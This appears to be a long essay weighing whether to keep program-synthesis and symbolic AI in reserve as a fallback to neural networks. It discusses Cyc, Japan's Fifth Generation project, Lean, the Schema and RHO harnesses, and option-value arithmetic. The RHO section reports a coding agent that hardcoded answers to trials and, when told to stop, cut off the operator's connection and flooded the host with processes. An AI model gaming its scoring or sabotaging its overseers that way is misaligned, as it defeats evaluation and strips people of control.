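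Their approach also contains a more general argument for waiting. If developers defer work on a possible danger until they have better evidence, they may learn that the worry was unfounded. If it wasn't, a remedy is easier to design once people know what the problem looks like. Applied to a fallback, the argument implies that waiting has option value too, because the money saved could be spent on whichever alternative looks best when a trigger appears.

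But deferral requires enough warning. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities won't jump suddenly when the inputs grow gradually. A stall would take time to recognize, and a transparency rule would probably take time to pass, but a serious accident might come without notice. Deferral also requires revival to be quick, which it might be if AI could do much of the rebuilding.

### A stall would also reduce the danger

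Shah and colleagues consider what would happen to their safety plans if the assumption were false. If progress hit a wall, much of their research would become less relevant, but the plans would "fail relatively gracefully", because AI would not become capable enough to cause the harms the plans are meant to prevent. A paradigm shift would be worse, because many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to rethink its approach.

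This removes the simplest safety argument for a fallback, that people will need a safer kind of AI if neural networks stall. If networks stall while they are still fairly harmless, the fallback has no very dangerous system to replace. If the fallback then carried progress further, it would itself be the paradigm shift that the plans cannot handle, although people might find a readable system easier to oversee.

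The argument depends on when the stall comes. Shah and colleagues define the wall as one that AI hits *before* it can cause severe harm. They wrote in 2025 that models might soon be capable of cyberattacks, which has since come true. A stall after AI can cause severe harm would leave existing models just as dangerous, and a long one would give people years to find new ways to misuse them.

Even so, a fallback would address only some of the danger from existing models. It could take over jobs where a network's mistakes are damaging. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A program without that information could make the same mistake, but engineers could see what information it used and check that it never exceeded a stated load. But a criminal who has a copy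 of a dangerous model can keep using it even if everyone else has switched to the fallback.

This argument doesn't affect the commercial and scientific reasons for a fallback. After a stall, companies would still want better products, and scientists would still want help with problems that the existing models couldn't solve. These benefits might be large, but a reserve justified on these grounds has to compete for funding with all other research, without the priority that many donors give to preventing catastrophes.

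The argument also doesn't apply to the other triggers. A transparency rule or a crisis could come while neural networks are still improving fast, which is when the safety case for an alternative would be strongest.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection to much of symbolic AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in the long run, general methods that exploit computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs as computing gets cheaper.

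The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision researchers discarded their hand-designed methods for detecting edges and shapes.

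However, Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that can use almost unlimited computation. Program synthesis is a form of search, and a system that builds its own library is learning. His criticism applies mainly to what people put in by hand, such as the building blocks of a domain-specific language. He wants AI that can "discover like we can" rather than just contain what we have discovered. DreamCoder fits that description fairly well, since it builds its library from a few basic operations.

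But a method can consume a lot of computation without getting much from it. Because the possibilities multiply with every added step, a brute-force search that can afford to try C programs in a language with b operations reaches a length of only about

n ≈ log C / log b

A thousand times as much computation lets the search reach programs about five steps longer in the four-operation language from earlier, but fewer than two steps longer in a language with forty operations.

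Knoop and Chollet describe a similar pattern in the ARC-AGI contest. Ryan Greenblatt's entry had a language model write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and scored 43%. Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about the same amount. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the contest this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, about 50,000 times as many.

Yet they report the same kind of curve for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, when it had more time to think, so diminishing returns from search are not limited to programs. Neural networks have an advantage because training also makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Program search needs an equivalent, perhaps a better library or a network to guide it.

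Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, tested whether program synthesis can improve through more computation instead of more handwritten code. They wrote Python solutions to 100 abstract reasoning puzzles, had language models recombine these into up to 100,000 new problems with solutions, and trained a smaller language model to write programs for unfamiliar puzzles. Adding more handwritten solutions soon stopped helping, but results kept improving as they generated more problems from the same solutions and sampled more programs for each new puzzle.

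That is a good result for program synthesis by Sutton's standard, but it depended heavily on large neural networks. When Li and colleagues used a stronger language model to describe the new problems, the share of puzzles solved by writing programs rose from 11% to 19%, while the share solved by a network that predicted the answers directly rose only from 13.5% to 15%. This kind of program synthesis scales well, but it would be hard to keep improving if a crisis put large models out of use.

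Searches that rely less on neural networks can also use plenty of hardware. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* presents two search algorithms that run across many computers in parallel. The programmer Stephen Diehl points out in *Program Synthesis* that a synthesizer also needs formal specifications or a carefully chosen set of problems for every domain and software library it works with. Statistical models, by contrast, can learn from existing messy code. He thinks building such synthesizers is probably unfundable in the usual ways, because it would pay so little in the short term.

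Sutton's bitter lesson is about the long run, though, and he accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Shah and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have fewer built-in assumptions about images than the older convolutional networks, and they overtook them only when the training data grew far beyond a million images. People who had to replace a neural system within a year, in a narrow field with little data, might do well with a language that experts had designed by hand. The bitter lesson is therefore a stronger argument against expecting program-based AI to lead the field than against using it as a stopgap.

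Sutton thinks the bitter lesson applies to language models too. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". This does little to support the case for program synthesis, because he expects the successor to be reinforcement learning, which gives a funder who wants to diversify another option to consider.

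### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat, then a professor at Stanford, started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down. He expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms. By 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years of work, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). *Cyc*, a critical history by Liu, puts the cost at $200 million, or about $5 million a year.

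Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning by asking whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can combine rules, for example that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and that happy people smile. Each rule has exceptions, so the conclusion is only very likely. But Cyc can print every step of the argument and the source of each rule, so people can read its reasoning in a way they can't read a neural network's.

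The rules came from specialists who looked for things that writers leave unsaid. If a sentence mentions a horse, a barn and "its head", readers know whose head it is because horses have heads and barns don't. The specialists wrote such facts in formal logic, making each as general as they could while keeping it usually true. Software helped them, but they checked each rule by hand. In experiments, larger teams generally produced less in total because the work became less coherent.

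Cyc also had trouble with search. Its general theorem prover, which could in principle work with any of its rules, was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. The team quietly turned it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Cyc instead used over 1,100 specialized reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the engineers asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

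Cyc never became the general intelligence Lenat had hoped for, and Liu finds no evidence that it was close. It did keep a company going, which MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes as a firm of 55 people that sold services to pay for its research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that in a later project, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other.

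Few AI researchers outside the company built on Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may be because the system was closed. The company released a free subset, OpenCyc, in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017.

Marcus acknowledges in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that many people who know of Cyc write it off as a failure, but he and others defend it. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, a Google engineer who worked on Cyc in its early years, says that techniques rooted in it, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Wolfram (2023) calls it a "magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, though he never managed to use it himself.

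Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models so that each could check the other. People would be suspicious of a language model's answer if no logical argument supported it, and of a conclusion from Cyc if it resembled nothing anyone had written. Under this proposal, Cyc would supplement language models rather than replace them.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. ICOT, the institute that ran it, stated in *Aim of the Project* that the core of future computing would be logical inference from stores of knowledge. The project set out to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. It cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's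 *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), the American computer scientists Feigenbaum and Shrobe evaluated the project's results. The machines reached their planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences per second, and they thought the system for running logic programs in parallel was excellent. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The computer manufacturers that owned the institute became disenchanted because the project gave their customers little they could use and its programming language was outside the mainstream.

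Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) was much more favorable. Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, had known the project's leaders since 1979 and admitted he might be biased. He called the project an "outstanding success" as science. The researchers had written a whole operating system in their logic language, and hundreds of young people had learned the latest methods. He thought the project's economic impact was probably close to zero, but considered it unfair to judge basic research by that measure after ten years.

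Bibel also saw a problem with the special hardware. While engineers were building it, general-purpose computers could improve enough to make up for their lack of specialization. He expected specialized machines to win eventually. In the meantime, he recommended keeping the institute open as something like a reserve for perhaps five more years, to maintain the systems and find uses for them. He stressed that the free software would be valuable only once it ran on standard machines.

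### Whether the money bought a fallback

A skeptic would see the two projects as a warning that patient funding may not be enough. Both had capable staff, working systems and many years to improve them, yet neither produced a general alternative that people could have switched to. Defenders usually answer that the projects failed because people had to write so much knowledge by hand. This explains well why Cyc grew so slowly, especially since larger teams got less done. A system that finds programs for itself and saves the useful parts would avoid that bottleneck.

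Handwritten knowledge explains less of the Fifth Generation project's trouble, because the project mostly developed machines and programming languages. Its main problem was a lack of useful applications. Handwritten knowledge also doesn't explain all of Cyc's difficulties. Cyc's engineers faced much the same explosion of possibilities as researchers in program synthesis, and they handled it by writing special reasoners. DreamCoder learns its own shortcuts, but it has done so on problems much narrower than common sense. No one knows yet whether library learning like DreamCoder's can do at scale what Cyc's engineers did by hand.

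Two famous disappointments don't prove that sustained support never works. Neural network research spent decades out of fashion before it took over the field. Both projects were also meant to lead AI, so nobody designed them as reserves or tested how fast they could expand in an emergency. They are a better reason for a funder to avoid closed systems, special hardware and projects without outside users than to abandon program synthesis. Small groups that publish their code and use ordinary computers would avoid most of those mistakes, but they would still have to show that their methods can handle larger problems.

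## The view that everyday use keeps program methods alive

Some program-based methods already handle larger problems because neural networks use them. Language models write programs, test them and store the useful ones every day, and companies pay for most of this. If this work already maintains the languages, tools and skills that a fallback would need, a separate reserve would duplicate it.

Hardly anyone has argued in full that everyday use keeps program methods alive. The argument draws on a debate among programming-language researchers over whether language models are absorbing program synthesis. It also draws on findings by developers of AI agents that the agents often do better when they put what they learn into code.

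### Whether language models absorb program synthesis

Fijalkow (2026) gave a tutorial, *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models?*, at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. He thinks language models have reshaped the field but often can't guarantee that their code is correct. In his view, this makes the field's foundations, such as type theory and the automatic analysis of code, more important than ever.

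Elizabeth Polgreen of the University of Edinburgh got her lectureship by promising to research program synthesis. In her talk *Making The Most Out Of Large Language Models For Program Synthesis*, she asks whether the subject is dead and whether she is still relevant. Her group gave GPT-3.5, an early language model, problems from a synthesis competition, each a logical specification of a single function. The model solved fewer problems than cvc5, a symbolic solver, but its wrong guesses were often close to a right answer, so the researchers used them to guide a symbolic search. The combination beat both the model alone and the same kind of search without the model.

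*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) makes a similar comparison with GPT-5 on four kinds of problem, including recursive functions and protocols for distributed systems. On each kind, a specialized symbolic tool beat or roughly tied with GPT-5, and ran faster on much weaker hardware. GPT-5 had only one attempt per problem, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the symbolic tools may have lost their lead.

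Someone had already stated all of these problems formally. Polgreen describes a harder job, turning an English description of a system into a formal model that a machine can verify. She considers this far beyond symbolic search unless the user gives it a lot of guidance. Language models have therefore taken over much of the work of turning requests into programs. Symbolic tools remain useful for precise specifications and for checking the result.

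### An agent that writes down the rules of a game

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on both. Schema is a harness, software that surrounds a language model and gives it tools and a place to keep files. The researchers tested it on ARC-AGI-3, the game-based successor to the grid puzzles. A player sees a grid of colored squares, has up to seven possible actions, and must discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

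Schema works in four steps, which the model can repeat in whatever order it finds useful:

1. **Hypothesize.** The model writes a program that describes the objects on the screen and predicts what each action will do.
2. **Certify.** The harness replays every action taken so far and reports each prediction that the program gets wrong. The model then revises the program.
3. **Plan.** The harness searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a target, without making any moves in the real game. The target can be winning, or a situation that would test a doubtful rule.
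4. **Act with verification.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If the screen ever differs from the prediction, it cancels the remaining actions and shows the model what happened.

The program P has the form

(ô, z′) = P(z, o, a)

where o is the current screen, a is the action, and z is whatever the program remembers from earlier. It returns a predicted next screen, ô, and an updated memory, z′. Certification requires ô to match what really happened after every recorded action. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue because the program had no rule for an object that changes colors. A certified program can still be wrong about situations that haven't come up, just as *drop, reverse* fitted the first example in the four-operation language.

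The certification step adapts a program synthesis technique from 2006 called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One component proposes a program, and another looks for a case where that program fails. The next proposal must fit that case as well as the earlier examples. In Schema, a language model proposes the programs and the game supplies the counterexamples.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the model developers' own coding harnesses, which already let a model keep notes and run code. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time.

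| Model | Score in its usual coding harness | Score in Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With the full system, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% on the ten hardest games. Replacing the program with prose notes lowered the score to 58.8%. Removing the comparison of predictions with results during play lowered it the most, to 52.4%.

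The programs were also reusable in a much longer test, a maze of 256 rooms called MazeBench. After about 20,000 actions, Schema's program had about 2,000 lines, while a version that kept prose notes had over 6,000 lines of notes. Early on, Schema inferred that the player slides on ice until something blocks the way. About 25,000 actions later, in an unfamiliar icy room, it used that rule to find a 38-action route, and every step went as predicted. Reuse over such a long run is encouraging for the view that everyday use will keep program libraries alive.

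But developers will keep using programs this way only as long as it helps, and stronger models may need them less. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. The gap shrank at maximum effort, with 21 wins using Schema and 19 using the basic harness. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games without a harness like Schema, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

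Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested the point directly on ARC-AGI-3's public games. One version of his agent described the rules in text, and a second also had to maintain a program. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better than the second at both levels of effort. A third version, which also had to simplify its program and check it against the history, scored highest in every setting of the main study but used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level and scored 96.0%, at less than a third of the token cost of the third version, which scored 98.8%.

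Rodionov's results suggest that a lasting, tested program is becoming less necessary. They don't show that models can do without code, because his text agents could still write and run short scripts. But a script that an agent throws away after use leaves little to build a fallback on.

### Robot code that runs without a language model

Schema needs its language model whenever a program has to change. RHO (Robotics Harness Optimization) comes closer to a fallback because it uses a language model to write a robot's control code, then runs the code without the model. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026, *RHO*) designed it as an alternative to systems in which a language model keeps correcting the code while the robot works. The strongest of those, CaP-Agent0, calls its model up to 66 times per attempt.

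RHO starts with a simple repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. In each round, it picks a repository and runs it on a few tasks in a simulator. A coding agent receives the rewards and a report of what went wrong. It can edit any number of files, run experiments in the simulator and ask how the scene has changed before it submits a new version. That version normally survives only if its total reward on the sampled tasks is higher than its parent's:

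Σ s(child) > Σ s(parent)

RHO then tests the survivors more widely. It keeps a repository as long as it has the best score on some test case that no other survivor covers, because a version that is mediocre overall may contain the only good solution to one problem. At the end, it selects the repository with the highest average reward. In the main experiment, the selected repository appeared in round 134 of 200, and the search cost about $2,800 in model usage.

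The researchers had to isolate the coding agent from the scoring system to prevent cheating. In an early run, they told an agent to stop writing fixed answers for individual trials. It responded by cutting off the operator's connection and flooding the host computer with processes.

On seven simulated tasks from the Robosuite collection, with 100 trials each, the finished code succeeded 70.0% of the time. CaP-Agent0 succeeded 68.3% of the time with its many model calls, but only 24% when it had to write the code in one attempt without feedback. The best result from a single long session with a coding agent was 30%, so most of RHO's success came from repeated selection. Results varied widely between tasks. RHO passed an object from one robot arm to another in 86 trials, compared with 20 for CaP-Agent0, but it restacked cubes in only 54, compared with 89, and assembled a nut in only one.

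A second benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, moves the objects or changes the instructions. RHO succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials and CaP-Agent0 in 18.2%. Two neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements did worse, with π0.5 at 12.8% and OpenVLA at 0%.

If the language model became unavailable, RHO's code would still control the robot. Engineers could also read the code and find, for instance, the rule that accepts a grasp only if the arm can reach both the object and the position it must be lifted to. But the code calls neural networks to recognize objects and plan grasps, so it is a run-time hybrid. All the tests were in simulation, and adapting the code to new tasks would require either a coding agent or skilled programmers.

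The symbolic solvers that coding agents wrote for Naik and colleagues can also search for new programs without a language model. A set of them solved 84.7% of the hardest string-rewriting tasks, about 16 percentage points more than language models did. Most of the solvers also worked unchanged on a real problem in historical linguistics, predicting how the sounds of words change, and together they reached 80.1%. Language models can therefore add working search tools to a reserve, at least for narrow kinds of problem.

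### Lean before and after the AI companies wanted it

The proof assistant Lean is an example of a symbolic tool that people maintained for years before AI developers discovered they needed it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Only Lean's core, about 8,000 lines of code, has to be correct.

Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research. He wanted to prove that software does what it should, according to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*. By 2015, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean had a small community that included Sebastian Ullrich, then a visiting master's student at Carnegie Mellon University. For several years, Ullrich was the only person besides de Moura who added code to Lean itself.

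Mathematicians supplied much of the rest. In July 2017, users created Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs. In December 2020, they began using Lean to check a difficult new proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, and *Nature* reported their success the following summer. By November 2021, their online forum had over 5,000 members, according to a history by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that now develops Lean.

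Large donations followed. In the fall of 2021, the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a center focused on Lean. De Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023 with donations that included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that users had come to expect a better product than a research project could deliver, and that "without this money, it would be impossible to run."

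AI companies began to achieve prominent results with Lean the next year:

| Date | Company | What it used Lean for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Proofs at silver-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| July 2025 | Harmonic and ByteDance | Proofs at gold-medal and silver-medal level, respectively, on the next year's problems |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | Proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős |
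| August 2026 | OpenAI | Certificates to accompany progress on ten research-level problems |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* explains that Lean is attractive because it rejects the faulty proofs that the company's AI can propose. Mathlib also gives an AI a large stock of results to build on. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for the year from October 2025 reports that the library contained more than 1.9 million lines of code by over 500 contributors.

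Lean was a good investment in the sense that a modest effort made it ready for use when demand surged. Volunteers had been building Mathlib for seven years by the time of DeepMind's Olympiad result. Lean also avoided most of the mistakes of Cyc and the Fifth Generation project, since it was open, ran on ordinary computers and had many outside users.

It was hardly an option in the usual sense, though, because nobody maintained it in case AI developers might want it. De Moura wanted reliable software and the mathematicians wanted to check proofs, and AI companies benefited from what they had preserved. This supports the view that everyday use can keep a symbolic tool alive, but those users had their own reasons to care about it.

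The companies were also slow to contribute. Harmonic gave its $300,000 in February 2026, a year and a half after DeepMind's Olympiad result. In July 2026, Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest donation in the Lean FRO's history. Before either donation, Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in July 2025, half to the Lean FRO and half to Mathlib. Heavy users may eventually pay for a tool they depend on, but philanthropists had to fund Lean in the meantime.

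Lean is also the best-known success among proof assistants. According to de Moura's *Lean*, others, such as Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, had communities too, but no AI system has used them to solve Olympiad problems with formal proofs. A funder choosing among proof assistants early on could easily have backed one of the others, so the return on Lean overstates the return on supporting proof assistants in general. The companies also wanted Lean because their neural networks had become good enough to use it, whereas people would turn to a fallback after neural networks had disappointed them or become unacceptable.

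### What everyday use may leave to decay

The main objection to relying on everyday use is that AI companies will maintain only what helps their neural networks, such as programming languages, proof checkers and test suites. They have less reason to maintain search that works without a large model, library learning like DreamCoder's, or the skills of people who can build such systems unaided.

These neglected parts would matter more in a crisis that put the large models out of use than after a stall. A funder who accepts the argument from everyday use might therefore still pay for a small reserve covering only them.

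Some symbolic search is still being developed and widely used. De Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, describes *grind*, a tool released in August 2025 that fills in steps of a proof without a neural network. By January 2026, Mathlib had used it more than 2,800 times. He says it also helps AI, which has far less to search through when *grind* can finish in one step what would otherwise take fifty. AI companies therefore have a reason to want better symbolic search. But *grind* proves statements it is given, which is a different task from inventing programs or finding useful building blocks.

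In program synthesis, new research often puts a language model inside the search, as in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) and *Narcissus* (2026). This keeps the search algorithms in use, though perhaps in forms that work badly without the model. The dependence is less worrying if the model is small enough for a research group to run on its own computers.

Library learning survives too, but it now tends to rely on the largest models. In NVIDIA's ASPIRE system, a coding agent collects reusable skills for controlling robots. The system depends on Claude Opus 4.6, and NVIDIA has not verified that it would work with weaker models. Rodionov's agents write ordinary Python rather than searching within a domain-specific language, and they carry nothing over from one game to the next. Neither system gives anyone much practice with DreamCoder's method of comparing solutions to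 find shared fragments.

Language models may also discourage people from creating specialized languages. Polgreen found that GPT-4 made many syntax errors in UCLID5, a little-used language for verification. To address this, her group asked the model to write code for an imaginary Python library, then designed a language around the patterns in its code. This is practical, but a language that suits the model may not be the best one for people or for a symbolic search. In *Programming Language Design in the Era of LLMs*, kirancodes asks whether the models are causing a "return to mediocrity" in language design.

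One of RHO's experiments gives similar evidence. A smaller model, Qwen, succeeded in 35.0% of the Robosuite trials when it could write any code, but in only 18.1% when it had to write a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Such machines are usually easier to verify than free-form code, but developers who care mostly about performance would have little reason to ask for them.

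There is less evidence about people. Shape of Code's *LLMs and doing software engineering research* (2023) describes a workshop on automated program repair, a field that some established experts were leaving while newcomers joined because of language models. It also cites a review that found 7 papers on language models in software engineering from 2020 and 160 from the first seven months of 2023, but those counts don't show whether older work shrank. Many experts have moved toward language models without leaving their field. In December 2025, for example, an NII Shonan Meeting in Japan brought together researchers in programming languages, security, software engineering and AI to discuss language models.

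Teaching is changing as well. In *RFC*, a public draft from 2026, Krishnamurthi says he is rethinking his programming-languages course from scratch because the reasons for taking one have changed. A new course could put more weight on specifying and checking programs, which would help a fallback, or it could put less on building the tools for that work.

The clearest signs of hiring are in formal verification. Gerko's gift paid for a team of five engineers to make Lean easier to use, and de Moura counts at least five AI start-ups that build on Lean. The Lean FRO's history also lists Pramaana Labs, which raised $27 million for verification in June 2026. These jobs keep people in practice at writing precise specifications and checking proofs, usually alongside a language model. They provide much less training in building a program synthesizer that works without a language model.

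## How to calculate what a fallback is worth

Much of the disagreement over program-based AI is about quantities, such as how likely a trigger is and how much sooner a fallback would be ready if someone had maintained the skills. Nobody knows these quantities well, but a calculation can show how much each would have to change before a funder should decide differently.

### The value of deciding later

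In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out the value of postponing an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land now or wait until more was known about the benefits of preserving it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

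Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let X be the future benefit of preserving the land and Y the future benefit of developing it, both unknown today. Someone who has to choose today can do no better than pick the one with the higher average. Someone who waits until X and Y are known can pick whichever turns out to be larger. The gain from waiting is

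E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This can't be negative, because a person who waits can always make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply used the averages.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investments, where it is called real options. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

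Fisher argues that the environmental and financial versions are equivalent, but the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a later proof that they are distinct, though related. The factory example shows how they can give different values. If the owners waited a year, learned nothing and built anyway, the investment would be worth only about $273, because they would lose a year's profit. The information is worth about $114 to someone who would wait anyway, but about $86 to someone who could have built at once.

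For a fallback, the second comparison is the useful one, and it matches the definition in the OECD chapter:

option value = expected value of deciding after learning − value of the best commitment now

One large difference between a program-based fallback and Pindyck's factory is that the ability to build the fallback may disappear while people wait. The factory's owners lose a year's profit by waiting, but they can still build afterwards. Pindyck notes that firms often get their investment opportunities from technological knowledge they have built up over time. McGrath and Nerkar treat a firm's first research in a new field as buying an option to expand later or leave.

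Mines are a closer comparison. Pindyck describes a model by Brennan and Schwartz in which an idle mine floods or caves in unless the owner pays for upkeep, and then costs much more to reopen. The owner can run the mine, maintain it while it is idle, or close it for good. Paying for a reserve of program-based AI is like paying for that upkeep. The model also explains why managers sometimes leave a mine shut after prices recover, and people might similarly hesitate to expand a reserve after a trigger.

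### A fallback that loses money if built now

Suppose building the full fallback costs 60, and it pays 300 if a trigger occurs and nothing otherwise. The chance of a trigger is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and the units could be billions of dollars.

- **Build now:** 0.1 × 300 − 60 = −30.
- **Drop it for good:** 0.
- **Wait, and build only after a trigger:** 0.1 × (300 − 60) = 24.

Dropping the fallback is the best commitment available now and is worth 0, so the option value is 24 − 0 = 24. Keeping the fallback ready can therefore be worth up to 24, even though building it now would lose money.

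The option value depends on the chance of a trigger in a way that may be surprising:

| Chance of a trigger | Build now | Wait and see | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −54 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10% | −30 | 24 | 24 |
| 20% | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 50% | 90 | 120 | 30 |
| 90% | 210 | 216 | 6 |

The value of a reserve peaks when the chance of a trigger is 20%, where building now and dropping the idea are equally good. If a trigger is almost certain, people might as well start building. Someone who is sure that neural networks are about to fail therefore has a strong case for a big program synthesis project but a fairly weak one for a reserve.

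The 24 is an upper limit, because it assumes that without a reserve there would be no fallback. Suppose the field lapsed and people could still build the fallback after a trigger, at a cost of 60, but so late that it would be worth only 200. Letting the field lapse would then be worth 0.1 × (200 − 60) = 14, and the reserve would add only 10. If people could rebuild from nothing as fast as from a reserve, the reserve would add nothing.

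People also have to recognize a trigger when it comes. If there were a further 10% chance that a false alarm led them to build the fallback needlessly, they would lose another 6 on average, and readiness would be worth at most 18.

### A yearly estimate

A funder usually has to decide whether to pay for another year. For that decision, the benefit of a reserve is roughly

B = p × w × T × V

Here p is the chance of a trigger in a given year, and w is the chance that the fallback works if people turn to it. T is the number of years by which the reserve shortens revival, and V is the value of having the fallback for one of those years.

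As an illustration, take a trigger chance of 2% a year, a 20% chance that the fallback works, four years saved and a value of $5 billion for each year:

0.02 × 0.2 × 4 × $5 billion = $80 million

If the reserve costs $50 million a year, it is worth having. But the margin is thin, and every input is a guess.

| Change to the inputs | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $80 million |
| The reserve saves half a year instead of four | $10 million |
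| The chance of working is 5% instead of 20% | $20 million |
| All four inputs are half as large | $5 million |
| All four inputs are twice as large | $1.28 billion |

If only one input changes, the reserve breaks even at a trigger chance of $50 million ÷ (0.2 × 4 × $5 billion) = 1.25% a year, a 12.5% chance of working, or two and a half years saved. Several guesses can easily be too optimistic at once, and lowering all four by just 12% would push the benefit below the cost.

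Economists have made similar estimates for other emergencies. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) asked whether governments should pay for spare vaccine factories. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1% a year. The program they studied would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that, and would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. They calculated that it would leave the world more than $500 billion better off.

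Glennerster and colleagues compare their program with what governments would do anyway, which is to build factories as fast as possible once a pandemic starts. They credit the program only with the value of getting vaccines sooner. Similarly, a reserve that keeps a fallback ready should be credited only with the revival time it saves. Counting everything the fallback would ever do overstates the reserve's value, unless nobody could revive the fallback without the reserve.

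Their estimates also drew on far better data, including a record of 476 epidemics since 1600 and measured losses of life, output and schooling. Even so, their estimate of the average yearly loss from pandemics, $712 billion, falls to $356 billion if pandemics are half as likely, and rises to $2.1 trillion if they discount future losses at 2% a year instead of 4%, which gives those losses more weight. There is no comparable record of AI paradigms that people abandoned and then urgently needed.

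A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, cited in the OECD chapter, gives another reason to concentrate on the basic inputs. It found that option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. According to the chapter, there is too little evidence to say whether this is true in general. For a fallback, though, the inputs are so uncertain that refining the theory of options would hardly change the answer.

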